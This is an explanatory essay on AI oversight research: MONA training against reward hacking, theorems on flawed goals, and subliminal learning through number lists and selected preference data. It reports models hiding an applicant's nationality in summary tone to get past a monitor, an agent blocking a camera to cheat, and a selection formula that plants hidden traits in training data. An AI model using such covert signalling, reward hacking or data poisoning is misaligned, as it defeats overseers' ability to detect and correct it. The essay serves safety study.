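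The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. When a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with the same figures, it stressed the very low disposable income. A loan officer might write either summary, and the monitor almost never flagged them. The researchers detected this by changing only the nationality on each application, which made the model's decisions much less accurate. The same change hardly affected the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

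The loan summaries are the closest of the three cases to the email accident. An inspector could read either summary and find nothing wrong, because both were acceptable and the signal was in which one the model wrote for which applicant. MONA prevented this signaling without detecting it, because the model's reward for writing a summary didn't depend on whether the summary helped it make a more profitable decision later.

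The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with a box, put two boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data for a neural-network version. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task 99.9 per cent of the time.

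That agent had perfect approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that did the task honestly. When they added random errors to the approval, agents that looked only one step ahead often failed at the task. Letting them look a few steps further restored their performance, and they still didn't cheat unless they could look far enough ahead to see the whole trick.

All three environments had a known trick and few steps, and the language model was small by current standards. The results are good evidence that the method removes the incentive it targets, but much weaker evidence about how well people could supply approval for an agent running a company.

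### Where the approval comes from

Approval protects people only if it doesn't depend on what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan office by having a second, fixed copy of the model make the decision and using the result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it quickly learned to convey the nationality to the fixed copy through the tone of the summary.

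The safest kind of approval they describe, which is also the most restrictive, depends on how the overseer would complete the task alone. They expect that it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful an action would be if the agent continued the task, since people can evaluate plans they could not have carried out. An overseer might also consult a prediction market, but traders could notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without explaining why. The overseer would then approve of the trick without understanding it.

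For the email assistant, the timing of the reward matters most. If the overseer scores each email before anyone has replied, the assistant earns nothing extra by picking the fatal second. But if the same step includes both sending the email and earning the point for a quick approval, MONA will train the assistant to choose among the 64 riskier moments, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm, but add that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

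MONA also limits performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it little approval, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it. In Go this limit brings no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is only a proxy, a baffling move might be brilliant or might exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still mostly detect and correct those systems' cheating.

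The MONA paper proves that its method can earn at least as much reward as a perfect imitation of a human expert. The proof sets the approval for each action equal to the reward the expert would actually earn after it. If the expert's usual next action leads to an average total reward of 10, and another action would let the expert finish with an average of 12, the agent takes the other action. It chooses this way at every step, so its average reward is at least as high as the expert's.

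But this guarantee fits poorly with the safety argument. The reward an expert would actually earn depends on facts the expert may not know. For the email assistant, an exact calculation would include the traffic and favour the same 64 moments. Approval from an overseer who can only estimate the value of each second would be safer, but the proof would no longer apply.

Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with something closer to a real overseer. Heath trained two simple models on examples, one to estimate how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate how likely it was to lead to cheating, and used the difference between the estimates as approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained the agent for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in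 the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The experiment therefore does not show whether learned approval would be safe in an agent trained long enough to be useful.

### Flawed goals and the safety of not knowing

Approval rates actions. Marklund and colleagues, whose example of the electricity grid came up earlier, study what happens when a goal rates only outcomes and the agent knows how to bring them about. Their simplest case has an endless list of possible outcomes. Say that one in 1,000 is safe and that one in a million is attainable in the world as it is. There is also an endless list of policies, and 99 per cent of them lead to safe outcomes. (The paper uses letters for these numbers.)

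An agent that picks a policy without knowing anything about the world ends up somewhere safe 99 per cent of the time. Another agent knows where each policy leads and has a goal that has nothing to do with what people want. It finds the attainable outcome that scores highest on its goal and picks a policy that leads there, and that outcome is safe one time in 1,000. The informed agent is less safe because it chooses an outcome first, and most outcomes are bad even though most policies are harmless.

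This generalises the arithmetic in the email example. The worker who sends an email at an arbitrary second only loosely resembles the uninformed agent, since real people know a good deal about the world. The gap between policies and outcomes is also an assumption of the model rather than a result. Marklund and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent one that has a random goal and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

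A designer can improve the second agent's prospects by putting information about human preferences into its goal. The paper's main theorem gives a minimum for how much. In the simple case, it is

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(target ‖ chance),

where p is the probability that a given outcome is attainable. The KL divergence compares two weighted coins, one that comes up "safe" as often as the designer requires and one that does so as often as a randomly chosen outcome. The general theorem has the same form, with an adjustment for how much the results vary.

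Suppose the designer wants a safe outcome 90 per cent of the time. The divergence between a 90 per cent coin and a 0.1 per cent coin is about 8.5 bits, so with p at one in a million, the goal must contain at least 8.5 million bits of information about what people want. To see why, imagine sorting all outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to fix the goal before anyone knows which group that is, so the highest-scoring outcome in each group must be safe 90 per cent of the time. Arranging this takes about 8.5 bits per group.

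But 8.5 million bits is only about a megabyte, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get a "prohibitive" amount by assuming much larger numbers for a coding agent. They suggest that it might take terabytes to specify one safe outcome, meaning a complete record of everything the agent will observe, and that the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones were unattainable. The theorem shows how these quantities multiply, but their sizes in practice are guesses.

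The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so an agent that learned one blackout is bad would learn nothing about a blackout a minute longer. Marklund and colleagues admit this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent knows how to sort outcomes into groups of equal value but can't generalize from one group to another. They argue that the minimum would still be huge, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too.

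That is reasonable for narrow groups of outcomes but doubtful for broad ones. "The grid runs much as it did last year" covers a huge number of detailed outcomes, and an agent could reach at least one of them in almost any world. If a designer could define that group, p would be close to 1, and the minimum in the example would fall from 8.5 million bits to about 8.5 bits. The hard part would then be writing a definition that a clever agent could not exploit, which designers of impact measures have been trying to do.

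Even a poor goal can be useful if the agent pursues it gently. Marklund and colleagues have the agent maximize

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(agent ‖ uninformed policies),

where the comparison is with a random choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the world. A small λ keeps the agent close to that random choice. They prove that however few bits the designer can convey, there is some goal and some value of λ with which the agent does better on average than the uninformed policies. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that some of those policies would in fact turn out better than others, so that a slight push in the right direction helps.

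According to the law, such a goal and λ exist, but the law doesn't provide a way to find them or guarantee a large improvement. If a designer sets λ too high, the result is the catastrophic agent again.

The theorems cover goals that a designer fixes in advance and that depend only on outcomes. Neither condition holds when an overseer rates each action as it comes up. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep correcting the goal while the agent works. They also explain that developers will be reluctant to stop rewarding outcomes, because a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but can't approve the individual steps without some idea of why they would help.

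### Number lists that carry a preference

An overseer who approves actions one at a time needs to be able to recognise a harmful one. Experiments on *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, show how badly this can fail when the actions are pieces of data for training another AI. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

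1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

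The student often names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for some animals in Qwen, an openly available model. Number lists worked better than the other kinds of data they tried, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

No inspector could object to any one of these lists, because a person asked to continue a list of numbers might plausibly write it, and none of the lists mentions an animal. The preference is in the statistics of the whole collection, because a model told to love cats picks slightly different numbers from one that wasn't.

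Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves. In one setting, the share of the student's answers naming wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent when it was given the same opening instructions as in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."). Without those instructions, the share was only 12.9 per cent. They found no effect with another model, Llama 3.1, or when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. Later experiments produced the effect with full retraining, using up to a million lists and a better-chosen learning rate, so part of the fragility seems to have come from the earlier set-up.

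Fragility has a drawback for an inspector, because someone who tested the wolf-loving student without the usual opening instructions would have seen almost nothing unusual about it.

### Choosing among ordinary examples

In subliminal learning a model with a hidden trait writes the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced similar effects without writing anything, by selecting from data that already existed. They used preference data, in which each example consists of a question, a better answer and a worse one. To plant a trait, they wrote an instruction such as "always respond in Spanish" and gave each example the score

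log [P(better | instruction) / P(worse | instruction)] − log [P(better) / P(worse)],

where P is the probability a language model gives to each answer. Suppose an instruction to love owls shifts the model's odds on two answers to a question about tax from 2 to 1 in favour of the better answer to 2.1 to 1. The example scores log 1.05, or about 0.05. It has nothing to do with owls, but it leans very slightly their way. The researchers kept the highest-scoring examples and trained a student on them without the instruction.

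The student replied in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. Other selections gave students a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler. According to the abstract of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same selection also worked on models with different architectures, whereas the student given the number lists was a copy of the teacher's own base model. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes of the same title, explain that the researchers had removed examples directly related to the trait.

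Others have since used the method on ordinary data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) selected examples from four existing collections, including one from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. From that collection, it kept the top 5 per cent of the pairs with positive scores. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small model chose 25,000 of 740,000 examples to make students either flattering or misaligned. Students trained on the selection showed more of the trait than students trained on 25,000 random examples.

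All 740,000 examples were already in a public dataset, so a list of approved items would have contained them all. The harm came from which 25,000 were selected. The number of possible selections was huge, since specifying one takes about 158,000 bits, though a great many of them would presumably have had the same effect.

Inspecting the examples one by one reveals almost nothing, for the same reason that one game seldom exposes a subtle chess cheat. Suppose 51 per cent of the selected examples leaned towards owls, compared with half of the full collection. Among 25,000 selected examples, 250 more than expected would lean towards owls, which is more than three times the excess chance would typically produce. But an inspector would find this only by knowing to measure the lean towards owls.

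*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* also describes a method, SALVE, that may get around this last difficulty by searching for an instruction that would account for the dataset as a whole. It recovered instructions that reflected the hidden traits, even when the student was a different model from the one that selected the examples. This is much more promising than reading the examples, though it might miss a trait that nobody can put into a short instruction.

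MONA would not have stopped the students from picking up the teacher's preference for cats. The teacher wasn't planning to pass it on and wasn't rewarded for doing so, but the preference still affected which of many equally acceptable lists it wrote. Removing an agent's reasons to exploit what its overseer can't see does not stop its habits from influencing its choices. When any acceptable item will do, an overseer can remove that influence by choosing at random. A random-number generator could have written the lists, and a lottery could have picked the 25,000 examples.
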